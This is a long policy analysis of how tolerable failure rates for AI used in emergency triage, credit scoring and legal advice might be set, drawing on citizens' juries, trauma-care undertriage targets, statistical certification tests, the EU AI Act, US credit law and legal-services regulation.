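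Members of the public have deliberated on AI in legal advice, but apparently no citizens' jury has considered its error rates. The Legal Services Board's *LSB Public Panel AI Powered Legal Services* (2026) reports on workshops where 60 people from England and Wales discussed how AI might change legal services over the next 5 to 15 years. They and the other participating panel members strongly supported using AI to improve access to justice but expected consumer protection alongside it.

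### A procedure for setting a limit

A health line that wants a jury to give a number for the tolerable failure rate has to ask for one. It can base the rest of the jury's design on the 77-item checklist in *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026), which was developed from criteria set by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The checklist covers recruitment, evidence, neutral questions and links to decision-makers. Four assessors found evidence that the Australian jury had met 67 of the items, but three of them had helped to run that jury, so the score may be too high.

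Before recruiting jurors, the health line should publish what it will do with the result. It could promise to adopt the jury's limit within three months or explain publicly why it will not. After they finished, the Irish jurors had to write to ministers to ask for a response. In Australia, the radiologists' professional college promised beforehand to consider the recommendations and send every juror a public response, according to the University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens’ Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare*. That arrangement is better, although the college does not decide which AI systems Australia approves.

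The line should then invite people at random from the area it serves and select about 30 who together match the population by age, sex, education and ethnicity. It should pay them and cover travel and childcare, or people with little money or time will drop out. A lender would need to include people it had refused, because a sample of its borrowers would contain nobody it had wrongly refused. A legal service should include people who have dealt with a legal problem without a lawyer.

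Jurors need to know what counts as a miss, how common emergencies are, how well the nurses do now and what usually happens after each kind of error. They should see counts per 10,000 callers as well as percentages. They should also hear from people affected by each kind of error, such as the family of someone whose heart attack the line missed and a patient who waited for hours behind people who did not need to be there.

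Each juror then makes a forced choice, privately picking one row from a table like the one for System A, before and again after the discussion. The table should contain only results the system has achieved in tests, along with the service callers would get without the AI. To fill in such a table, a lender would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants it normally refuses, or state its assumptions about them.

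Suppose, after the discussion, 14 of 30 jurors choose to catch 90% of emergencies, 12 choose 95%, three choose 99% and one chooses 100%. The most popular choice is 90%, but 16 jurors want to catch more than that. If all 16 prefer 95% to 90%, then 95% wins a direct vote by 16 to 14. It also beats 99% by 26 to four, provided the jurors who chose 90% prefer 95% to 99%. The line should hold these votes instead of assuming the result, and it should publish the split, because the closer vote would be reversed if two jurors changed their minds.

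The line should record both the chosen row and the error ratio behind the choice. Choosing 95% implies that a miss is between 144 and 388 times worse than a false alarm. By the formula for weighing one error against another, the line should then send a caller to hospital if the chance of an emergency exceeds a threshold between 0.3% and 0.7%. If a better system arrives, the line can apply the same ratio to that system's results without calling the jury back. A jury on legal advice could supply the missing ratio between wrong citations and needless checks by a lawyer.

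Fees and expenses for the 36 British jurors came to £18,900, not counting any payment to experts or facilitators. A small clinic could not afford that for every product, but hospitals that use the same system could share a jury, or a national body could run one for all of them. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent British citizens' assembly on AI, which could take on some of this work.

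Finally, the authority has to respond to the jury. It may have a good reason to depart from the jury's choice, for example if local hospitals cannot take 3,400 needless arrivals for every 10,000 callers. If it does depart, it should publish the limit it will use and the ratio that limit implies. If it keeps System A at 90%, it is treating a miss as no worse than 144 false alarms. Callers can then see that the limit reflects a shortage of hospital beds rather than the jury's view of the harm.

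## Fixing a number in advance

A public authority, or a professional body acting as one, can fix a single tolerable failure rate for every organisation before anyone tests a system, whereas a hospital that consults a jury sets a limit only for itself. A regulator considering this for AI triage can learn from trauma care, where American surgeons have had such a rate for at least 20 years.

### The 5% target for injured patients

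The Committee on Trauma of the American College of Surgeons says that fewer than 5% of seriously injured patients should be undertriaged, and it accepts overtriage of 25% to 35% to achieve this.

The target covers two decisions. In field triage, an ambulance crew decides whether to take an injured person to a trauma centre, which has the staff and equipment for severe injuries, or to an ordinary hospital. In team activation, a trauma centre decides whether its full trauma team should meet the patient on arrival. Undertriage means taking a seriously injured patient to an ordinary hospital or meeting them with too small a team.

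Davis, Dirks and colleagues (2017), in *Attempting to validate the overtriage/undertriage matrix at a Level I trauma center*, traced the figures through the College's manuals. In the 2006 edition, which covered only field triage, the College wrote that "it was generally agreed" that overtriage of 25% to 50% was acceptable if it kept undertriage below 5%. In 2014 the College lowered the top of the overtriage range to 35% because "most agree" with that figure, kept the 5% limit on undertriage, and began to assess team activation as well. Davis and colleagues found no study that validated the recommended ranges in either edition.

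The general policy of accepting more overtriage to avoid undertriage has better evidence. *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues) cites a study in which seriously injured adults were 20% less likely to die in hospital if they went to a top-level trauma centre. This is a good reason to keep undertriage in the field low, but it doesn't justify a limit of 5% rather than 3% or 10%.

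The College has no legal power of its own, but some states give its standards legal force. The Pennsylvania Trauma Systems Foundation (2026) accredits that state's trauma centres, and state law requires the Foundation's standards to comply with the College's guidelines, with few exceptions.

Even so, the 5% works more as a target than as a limit. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) lists over- and undertriage rates among the things trauma centres must audit, but the list gives no maximum for either. The manual does set strict limits on other things. At larger centres, a trauma surgeon must reach the bedside within 15 minutes in at least 80% of the most urgent cases, and no centre may turn trauma patients away for more than 400 hours in a reporting period. Hospitals have much more control over their surgeons' rotas than over their undertriage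 rates. A new edition of the manual came out in October 2026 and takes effect a year later.

### How trauma centres have done

Trauma centres have often missed the target for team activation by a wide margin. Dunham, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients*, pooled seven studies and found an undertriage rate of 52.2%. Rates ranged from 15.3% to 84.6%, so none of the seven met the target. In Norway in 2023, 24.0% of severely injured patients arrived without a trauma team to meet them, according to *The Norwegian national trauma registry*.

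The size of the gap depends partly on the formula. The pooled figure divides the number of seriously injured patients who did not get the full team by all seriously injured patients. The matrix method in the College's 2014 manual divides the same number by all patients who did not get the full team, most of whom had lesser injuries. At the Ohio hospital where Dunham and colleagues work, 363 seriously injured patients did not get the full team, which is 64.2% of the 565 seriously injured patients but 21.7% of the 1,671 patients without a full team.

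The matrix formula would be useless for the health line, where only 2% of callers have an emergency:

| | Emergencies missed, as a share of all emergencies | Emergencies missed, as a share of callers kept at home |
|---|---|---|
| System A, reset to catch 95% | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| System A | 10.0% | 0.3% |
| System B | 40.0% | 0.9% |
| Send nobody | 100.0% | 2.0% |

Every option in the second column meets a 5% limit, including the one that leaves all 200 emergency patients at home. A regulator that adopted the 5% figure without checking the formula behind it would rule out none of these options.

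The College's definition of a serious injury is also a problem because staff have to decide whether to call the team before they can apply it. The definition requires an Injury Severity Score of 16 or more, which staff can work out only after diagnosis. The score adds the squares of the severity grades for the three worst-injured parts of the body. At the Californian hospital that Davis and colleagues studied, staff followed activation criteria adapted from the College's for 99% of 7,031 patients, but the matrix still gave an undertriage rate of 24%.

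Many of those apparent failures look like reasonable decisions. Of the 1,256 undertriaged patients, about 4.5% died, compared with 32% of the 1,026 seriously injured patients who got the full team. The undertriaged patients arrived in better condition, so their lower death rate doesn't prove that a smaller team did them no harm. But the hospital reviewed 14 delayed abdominal operations in this group and found only three of the delays unjustified. The hospital's undertriage rate was nearly five times the target, but this was weak evidence of unsafe care.

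### What it would cost to meet the field target

Ambulance services also miss the 5% target for undertriage, but they do much better on overtriage. Newgard, Fischer and colleagues cite a review that found undertriage of 14% to 34% and overtriage of 12% to 31%. *Prospective Validation of the National Field Triage Guidelines*, a study of 53,487 patients, found that the criteria for ambulance crews had a sensitivity of 66.2% and a specificity of 87.8%. Crews could therefore catch more serious injuries by sending more people to trauma centres.

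*Cost-Effectiveness of Field Trauma Triage among Injured Adults* used records of 79,937 patients in the western United States to estimate what this would cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health.

| Strategy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cost per QALY gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate sensitivity | 71.2% | 66.5% | Baseline |
| Current practice | 87.2% | 64.0% | $88,000 |
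| High sensitivity | 98.6% | 17.1% | $1,317,333 |

The study counted anything under $100,000 as good value, so current practice qualifies and the high-sensitivity strategy is far too expensive. The strategy also meets the College's target for sensitivity but not for specificity, which must be at least 65%. If 3.1% of patients are seriously injured, as in the prospective study, moving from current practice to high sensitivity would catch 35 more seriously injured patients in every 10,000 patients. It would also send about 4,540 more people to trauma centres unnecessarily, or roughly 130 for each extra serious injury caught. Newgard, Staudenmayer and colleagues found that care at a top-level trauma centre cost $5,590 more per patient on average than at an ordinary hospital.

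Whether the high-sensitivity strategy is worth its cost depends on whether the result is expressed per life or per QALY. The strategy would save 3.7 more lives a year for $8.78 million, or about $2.4 million per life in the first year. That is of the same order as the £2,264,000 that HSE uses for a workplace death, so an ALARP assessment might require the strategy even though its cost per QALY is too high to justify it. Cost per QALY is the better guide for a health service that could spend the money on other patients.

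Capacity is a constraint as well as money, and the existing hospitals could not meet the 5% target. Davis and colleagues cite an estimate that Pennsylvania's trauma centres would need five times their capacity to meet it, and another that American centres would need 51% more capacity to take every undertriaged patient.

### Certifying an AI against a fixed number

Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that regulators should set numerical limits on AI failure rates. They object that current laws require safety without specifying how much. Their proposal has two stages, so that nobody can pass off a value judgement as an engineering result. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs over which the system must meet it. Then a statistical test determines whether the system passes.

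The test examines whether small changes to an input make the system change a correct answer. For the health line it would work like this:

1. The tester draws a random sample of emergencies that the system already classifies correctly.
2. The tester makes many slightly altered copies of each one, for instance by rewording the symptoms, and keeps every change within the permitted range.
3. The system assesses each copy, and the tester records the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
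4. The tester checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, using the Anderson-Darling test. If they don't, the tester rescales them with a formula called the Box-Cox transformation and checks again.
5. From the curve, the tester calculates the probability that a wrong answer's confidence will cross a set threshold.
6. The tester averages these probabilities over the sampled emergencies and adds a margin for sampling error, using a result called Hoeffding's inequality. The system passes if the total is no higher than the authority's limit.

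Suppose the wrong-answer scores for one caller average 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the threshold is 0.50. The threshold is three standard deviations above the average, and a normal curve puts about 0.13% of scores beyond that point. The tester can therefore estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 740 without seeing any failures. The tester also doesn't need access to the system's internal workings, so a regulator could use the test on a commercial product.

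The estimate depends on the assumption that the scores are normally distributed. Levy and Perl report that it came within 1% of the exact answer on a small network for avoiding aircraft collisions, which is accurate enough to check a 5% limit. But they propose a limit of one in a billion for a car's emergency braking system, and an error of one percentage point is ten million times as large as that limit. On a normal curve, a one-in-a-billion failure is about six standard deviations from the average, where a tester would have almost no data to show whether the curve still fits.

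With language models, the scores often failed the normality check, even after rescaling, when researchers added random typing errors to the text. The estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the truth in one experiment, but Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee no longer holds. They suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the scores become normal, or checking every possible input, which is impractical for a large model. Callers having a heart attack may well make typing errors, so a certificate that excluded such errors would be of little use to a health line.

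The most serious problem for triage is that the test starts from cases the system gets right, so it never examines the ones the system always gets wrong. System A misses 20 of 200 emergencies. If it classified the other 180 correctly however callers worded them, it could receive a nearly perfect certificate despite its 10% miss rate. The certificate measures how stable the correct answers are, which is worth knowing, but a regulator would still need an ordinary test of how many emergencies the system misses.

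Levy and Perl also say that the certificate does not cover fairness, deliberate attacks or inputs outside the tested range, and that a provider has to repeat the test after any material change. They describe the braking system as a proof of concept and give no test results for a real one.

### How many cases a proof takes

An ordinary test of the miss rate needs no assumption about bell curves. If a system misses a share p of emergencies, the chance that it catches all of n independent emergencies is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show at 95% confidence that p is below 5%, the tester needs enough emergencies to make a perfect score unlikely for a system that misses 5%:

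0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n = 59

If 2% of callers had emergencies, the health line would need about 2,950 callers to find 59. It would also have to follow up the callers the system told to stay at home, since any missed emergencies would be among them.

A test this small fails many good systems. A larger test can allow a few misses and still give 95% confidence:

| | 59 emergencies, no misses allowed | 181 emergencies, up to 4 misses allowed |
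|---|---|---|
| Callers needed at a 2% base rate | 2,950 | 9,050 |
| Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of passing if it is 2% | 30% | 70% |
| Chance of passing if it is 1% | 55% | 96% |

The two tests protect callers equally well against a system that misses 5%. The larger test mainly makes a good system less likely to fail by chance, so a regulator could reasonably let providers choose it and pay for the extra cases. A separate limit for each group of patients would need a sample of this size for every group.

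Far stricter limits need far more evidence. Levy and Perl take their figure of one in a billion from aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion working hours. They note that a developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they don't give the answer. At 99% confidence, with no failures, it is:

ln(100) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 billion trials

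Hoeffding's inequality, which they cite for this calculation, requires many more:

ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 billion billion trials

The second figure is so much larger because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't take into account that failures are rare. Its margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many trials. Even for the 5% limit at 95% confidence, it would require 600 emergencies without a miss instead of 59.

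A computer that ran a million trials a second would finish the first test in 77 minutes and the second in about 73,000 years. For triage, even the first test isn't feasible if the trials have to be real emergencies, because if 2% of callers have one, the health line would need 230 billion callers.

Aviation doesn't prove its figure this way either. Its main software standard, DO-178, requires engineers to document and check the whole development process. Those checks are informative because conventional code is predictable, but nobody can inspect a neural network in the same way. Levy and Perl add that no commercial crash has ever been attributed to a failure of software certified under this standard, but their source dates from 2011. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software followed its specification when it pushed the nose down in response to a faulty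 sensor. Whether that counts as a software failure depends on how failure is defined, as it does in triage.

AI regulators can usefully adopt aviation's practice of stating a limit before anyone builds the system. But aviation's limit of one in a billion makes no sense for triage, where Kaiser's nurses rated a third of critically ill patients as less urgent than they were.

### Whether to fix a number

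The best argument for fixing a number in advance is that it stops a provider from choosing a limit its test results already meet. It also lets outsiders check whether a system passed. A patients' group that knows the limit is 5% only has to read the test report, whereas to check an ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) assessment it would have to examine the cost of every rejected safeguard.

A fixed number also protects everyone equally, whereas a human baseline would let Kaiser's worst hospital use an AI that its best hospital would have to reject.

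Critics can fairly call such numbers arbitrary, and "it was generally agreed" is a weak basis for setting one. Levy and Perl compare them to speed limits, which reflect the accidents that society will accept in return for mobility and do not guarantee that every driver below them is safe. The comparison is a good reply to the complaint that 5% could as easily have been 4% or 6%, but it is a poor defence of a number missed in all seven pooled studies, because a limit that most trauma centres fail does little to separate good centres from bad ones.

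An unmet target might still encourage improvement. At one Norwegian hospital, undertriage in trauma team activation fell from 32% in a 2006 study to 28% in 2013 and 15% across 2018 and 2023, according to *Trauma undertriage at a University Hospital in North Norway*, though these figures don't show that a target caused the fall. Either way, a regulator that wants an ambitious target should publish it separately from the limit a system must meet before anyone may use it.

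A more practical worry is that hospitals could game the rate. One of the formulas in the Washington State Department of Health's *Undertriage Calculation Methods* (2021) counts only patients who met the hospital's own criteria for calling the team but did not get it. A hospital could improve its score by tightening the criteria so that fewer patients qualified. The Californian hospital's undertriage rate would be about 1% by that formula, but it was 24% by the matrix and 55% as a share of all seriously injured patients.

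AI providers could also retake a test until their system passes. A system that misses exactly 5% of emergencies has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-case test by luck. If its provider took the test 20 times with fresh cases and reported only the best result, the chance would rise to 63%. Levy and Perl allow providers to narrow the range of inputs until a system qualifies, which could be exploited in a similar way, although they would require the provider to disclose what the certificate leaves out. An authority can prevent most of this by fixing the formula and the range of inputs along with the number, keeping the test cases secret and recording every attempt.

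The hardest objection to answer is that one number cannot suit every setting. *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* compared triage tools for English ambulance services and found that four were each the best for some balance of sensitivity and specificity. A service's choice among them should depend on how common major trauma is and how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. A region with one distant trauma centre may also be unable to handle as much overtriage as a city can.

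An authority could fix different numbers for different settings, just as roads have different speed limits. Or it could fix the relative weight of each kind of error instead of the error rate, for example by ruling that a missed emergency counts as much as 100 false alarms. Each service would then set its threshold to suit its own callers. A fixed weight adapts better to local conditions than a fixed miss rate, but callers would find it harder to check.

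A fixed limit gives a provider no reason to improve once the provider has met it. HSE's approach to workplace risk combines a ceiling with a duty to keep reducing risks that are already below it. For the health line, a regulator could set a maximum miss rate of 10%, which System A would just meet, and still require the nurse call-back that brings the rate down to 7%. The regulator would also need to set a maximum for false alarms.

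In credit, a regulator could easily check whether lenders stayed within a limit on defaults, but lenders would meet the limit by refusing more people. A limit on wrongful refusals would address that harm directly, but to enforce it the regulator would have to make lenders approve some applicants at random.

At least one failure in legal advice, the invented case, suits a fixed number very well. A regulator could rule that at most 1% of the documents a system drafts may contain one. By the same arithmetic as for triage, 299 documents without an invented case would show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit. A limit on missed deadlines would be much more expensive to test, because lawyers would have to work out each client's deadlines before they could count the ones the system left out.

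## What current rules require when they give no number

The rules that cover AI in triage, credit and legal advice almost never specify an error rate. They use words such as "appropriate", "reasonable" and "sound", and the organisation they are supposed to constrain usually turns those words into a limit.

### What the EU AI Act asks of a provider

The EU AI Act has the most explicit duty of this kind, for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires them to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently for as long as they are in use. In its instructions to the bodies that write technical standards, the European Commission defined accuracy as the system's ability to do the task it was designed for, which, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, is different from the share of correct answers. On that reading, a triage system that sent nobody to hospital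 would not be accurate, even if that was the right decision for 98% of callers.

According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider must first design risks out as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for those that remain, and give deployers the information and training they need. Any risk left after that must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The sentence doesn't specify who decides this, but risk management is the provider's duty, so the provider makes the judgement first.

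The article applies this test to each hazard and to the system as a whole. So a provider whose triage system outperformed nurses overall would still have to justify a high miss rate for severe asthma attacks.

The Act doesn't set an error rate, but it also requires the provider of every high-risk system to state one. The technical documentation must list and justify the metrics used and give the expected accuracy, both overall and for particular groups of people. The instructions for deployers must declare the accuracy level too.

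### The four choices left to the provider

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that determine whether a system counts as accurate enough, and the Act leaves all four to the provider. Much depends on these choices at the health line, where System A catches 180 of 200 emergencies and raises 1,960 false alarms, while System B catches 120 and raises 490.

The provider begins by choosing what to measure.

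| Metric | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all callers sorted correctly | 80.2% | 94.3% | B |
| Recall: another name for sensitivity | 90.0% | 60.0% | A |
| Precision: share of callers sent to hospital who have an emergency | 8.4% | 19.7% | B |
| Balanced accuracy: average of sensitivity and specificity | 85.0% | 77.5% | A |
| F1 score: precision and recall combined, with equal weight | 0.15 | 0.30 | B |
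| F2 score: the same, with more weight on recall | 0.31 | 0.43 | B |

All six are standard, and a provider could write a plausible justification for any of them.

The next choice is how to balance several metrics against each other. The F-score does this with a parameter called β, which sets how much recall matters compared with precision:

F = (1 + β²) × caught / ((1 + β²) × caught + β² × missed + false alarms)

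Textbooks often describe β = 2 as treating recall as twice as important as precision. A provider could choose it, tell a regulator that it had put missed emergencies first, and still get the system that misses 80 of them. System A scores higher only when β is above 3.5. Few people who read "F2 score" in a technical file would guess this, so there is good reason to prefer separate figures for each kind of error, though the provider must still set a limit for each one. Multiplying each missed emergency by a stated weight is easier to check, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that some ethicists object to weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service at all.

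The provider also chooses the test cases. These should resemble the people who will use the system, so developers usually try to give the test set the same mix of, say, ages and sexes as the population, a method called stratified sampling. Doing this for several characteristics at once takes a lot of data. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations, so 200 emergencies would average only five per combination. A provider can balance each characteristic separately instead, but the test might then include hardly any older women from one minority. Some people may also ring more than once. If one person's calls are split between the training and test data, the result will be a poor guide to how the system handles new callers.

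The Act also doesn't specify whether a provider should compare its minimum sensitivity with the test estimate or with the lower end of the confidence interval. System A caught 180 of 200 emergencies in its test, a sensitivity of 90% with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 94%. If its provider had set a minimum of 88%, A would pass on the estimate but fail on the lower end of the interval.

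The last step is to set the acceptance threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest starting from what the system replaces. In their example, a hospital gives high-risk patients yearly skin checks with a dermatologist, while everyone else relies on a general practitioner to notice a suspicious mole. An AI that took over the dermatologist's checks should perform better than dermatologists, but one that only assisted the general practitioner could be less accurate. If an AI does something that nobody did before, there is nothing to compare it with, and the provider has to decide directly how much harm is acceptable. The provider could use a human baseline, ALARP, a citizens' jury or another authority's number, and the accuracy requirement doesn't favour any of these.

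Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues partly defend the vagueness, arguing that uniform thresholds cannot work because the Act covers too many different uses. That is true of the Act as a whole, since no single error rate could suit both exam marking and emergency calls. The argument is much less convincing for a single task. Someone could set a maximum rate of invented cases in legal documents without also having to set one for triage.

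### Which systems the duty covers

The EU AI Act directly requires accuracy only of high-risk systems, so whether Article 15 applies depends on a system's classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, explains how the Commission interprets the high-risk categories. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

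Emergency triage software can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It is high-risk as a regulated product if it counts as a medical device and device law requires an outside assessment. If it only orders the queue in an emergency department, without clinical assessment or diagnosis, it is high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes emergency triage. The health line's system weighs symptoms, which looks like clinical assessment, so it would probably count as a device.

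A provider can't avoid the duty by having a person make the decisions. In one of the European Commission's examples, an AI marks waiting emergency calls as life-threatening and a human call-taker makes every decision, but the AI is still high-risk. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines, so the position of consumer chatbots is less clear. The Commission lists a chatbot that assesses the urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service as high-risk. But OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment, and could argue on that basis that it is not a medical device, no matter how many people ask it whether to go to hospital.

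A credit system is high-risk if its purpose is to evaluate a person's creditworthiness or produce a credit score. This includes systems that produce a credit agency's scores, even when somebody else uses those scores to decide on a mortgage or a tenancy. The Commission's draft excludes systems for company loans, systems whose main purpose is to detect fraud, and systems for credit it classes as non-essential, such as travel loans and premium credit cards. A provider that relies on the last exclusion has to show that its system serves only such products.

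The draft also leaves out systems that only set prices. A system that both assesses borrowers and sets their interest rates is high-risk, but a separate pricing system is not, even if it uses the credit score. This gap is significant because a lender that wrongly rates a borrower as risky may still grant the loan but charge thousands more in interest, which could do as much harm as a refusal.

The Act's accuracy duty covers almost no legal advice. Its category for justice covers tools that help judges, or bodies that settle disputes out of court, interpret the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. Tools for the parties and their lawyers fall outside it because the parties do not act on behalf of a court. Chatbots on court websites that tell visitors about deadlines and remedies are also excluded. Software that suggests precedents could therefore be high-risk when a judge uses it but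 have no accuracy duty under the Act when a tenant does.

This makes some sense, because a judge's decision binds people, whereas an opponent or a judge may catch a mistake in a tenant's argument. But they can catch only mistakes that reach a court. If a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline and the tenant never files a claim, neither will see the error.

### Who checks, and from when

Most systems on the Annex III list can go on sale without an outside check. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, a law firm's copy of the provision, shows that every category except biometrics follows a procedure based on "internal control". Under that procedure, set out in the firm's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation to see whether the system meets the requirements, and checks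 that its development process matches the documentation. A company that sells credit-scoring software can therefore choose a limit, test the software against it and certify the result itself.

Triage software that is a medical device gets more scrutiny if device law requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to assess products. If a system is both a regulated product and on the Annex III list, the provider has to follow the product procedure. A notified body can question the error limit a provider sets, but it has no official rate to compare that limit with.

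A technical standard could have narrowed the provider's freedom, but in January 2026 the European standards bodies were still drafting the one on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. A provider that followed the published version would be legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirements. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for measuring accuracy, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not establish whether anyone was developing them.

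These delays helped to postpone the duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved that date to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, therefore, providers of triage or credit-scoring software do not yet have to meet Article 9 or Article 15.

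Some systems will not have to meet the Act's requirements even after the relevant date. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before then, it can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a final deadline of August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities, but not for those sold to private lenders. The exemption gives providers a reason to launch early and could discourage them from improving an older system, since a large enough improvement would bring it under the new requirements.

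Once the duties apply, national authorities will be able to demand a provider's documentation and impose fines of up to €15 million or, for a large company, 3% of its worldwide turnover if that is higher. An authority should have little trouble penalising a provider that never justified its metrics, but much more trouble penalising one that had argued in detail for a lenient limit. It would have to show that "appropriate" meant something stricter, and no court has interpreted the word yet.

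### Credit in the United States

American credit law sets accuracy duties for data and methods, but not for the rate of wrong decisions. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires credit bureaus, the companies that compile people's borrowing records, to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" in their reports. A bureau that makes a mistake has not broken this rule if its procedures were reasonable, so in practice "reasonable procedures" matters more than "maximum possible", even though "maximum possible" sounds stricter than ALARP.

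Maximum possible accuracy had been the legal standard for credit reports for four decades when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, sent Congress a study of credit report errors in 2012. The FTC had 1,001 consumers check their reports. Correcting errors moved about 5% of them into a better credit-risk tier.

Courts can decide afterwards that a procedure was unreasonable. TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus, used to compare only people's first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and flagged anyone who matched. A jury awarded 8,185 of these people a total of more than $60 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could sue over the false alerts. The case established that matching on names alone was inadequate,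 but it did not set an acceptable rate of false matches.

The duty is also limited to the report. A borrower whose file is correct can still get a score that wrongly predicts default, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not treat that as an inaccuracy.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, comes closer to regulating the prediction itself. It defines a scoring system as "demonstrably and statistically sound" if the developer bases it on data about creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period, builds it to evaluate creditworthiness, validates it by accepted statistical methods, and revalidates it periodically. The definition contains no minimum accuracy, so a weak model could satisfy it if the statistics were done properly. The developer also has to know which applicants were creditworthy, but a lender never learns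 this about the people it refused.

Failing the test only prevents a lender from using an applicant's age as a factor in a score. Even if the system passes, the lender may not count old age against anyone. A lender that leaves age out doesn't have to pass the test.

Bank regulators took a similar approach in their guidance on model risk, first issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The guidance asked banks to have someone independent of a model's developers test and challenge the model, and to compare its predictions with what happened. Each bank set its own tolerance for error, and examiners reviewed how it did so. That suits bank supervision, which aims to stop banks from losing too much money. A bank that refuses too many good borrowers may lose some profit but is unlikely to fail as a result.

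Leaving aside discrimination law, then, none of these rules sets a limit on wrongful refusals.

### Legal advice: permission, monitoring and punishment

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help people recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The regulator approved limits on what the system does but set no error rate. The system does not propose case law, because the regulator considered the risk of invented cases high, and it takes each step only with the client's approval. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

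Barring an AI system from a task sets a failure limit of zero for that task without testing. For example, a system that never cites cases cannot invent any. This works for small debt claims, which rarely depend on precedent, but it would not work for a general legal chatbot, whose users may need case law. It also does not address missed deadlines or badly drafted claims, for which the regulator relies on the solicitors.

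Utah has come closer to measuring failures. In 2020 the state's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies can offer legal services that the usual rules would forbid, some through software. The court's order named three harms to look for: a client gets an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result, fails to exercise a legal right through ignorance or bad advice, or buys an unnecessary or inappropriate service. Companies report on the services they deliver, and the court's staff compare the harm with the total number of services.

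These are good definitions, and the second covers the overlooked claim that no citation check would find. But the count is unreliable to the extent that it depends on clients complaining. Suppose two of 10,000 clients complain of harm, a rate of one in 5,000. If only one harmed client in 50 realises what happened and complains, the true rate is one in 100. A low complaint rate is reassuring about errors that clients notice, such as paying for something useless, but it is very weak evidence about the loss of rights they never knew they had.

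The FTC took action against DoNotPay after the company had sold subscriptions to what it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. An order that became final in early 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and it bars the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

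This order holds DoNotPay to a human baseline only because the company advertised one. A company that promises "general legal information" has far less to prove, even if its customers use the product in the same way. The easiest way to comply is therefore to promise less rather than build a better chatbot. A modest claim still has some value if it persuades people to check the answer with someone else.

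### Approval, process or liability

These regimes use approval before a system reaches the public, duties about how an organisation builds and tests it, and liability after it has done harm.

| Regime | Who picks the limit | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, triage software that is a medical device (from August 2028) | Provider | Notified body before sale, then authorities | No certificate, or a fine |
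| EU AI Act, credit scoring (from December 2027) | Provider | Provider before sale, then authorities | Fine |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Credit bureau | Courts and regulators | Damages or penalties |
| Regulation B's test for scoring systems | Lender | Regulators and courts | Lender may not use age in the score |
| Garfield.Law's authorisation | Regulator for barred tasks, firm for the rest | Regulator | Disciplinary action or loss of authorisation |
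| Utah's sandbox | Court | Court's staff, using companies' reports | Removal from the sandbox |
| FTC's order against DoNotPay | Company, through what it advertises | FTC | Penalties for violating the order |

Liability depends on victims finding out that something went wrong. The family of someone sent home with a heart attack usually will, but a borrower wrongly refused a loan usually won't, nor will a tenant whose chatbot never mentioned a claim they could bring. Checks before use therefore matter most in credit and legal advice.

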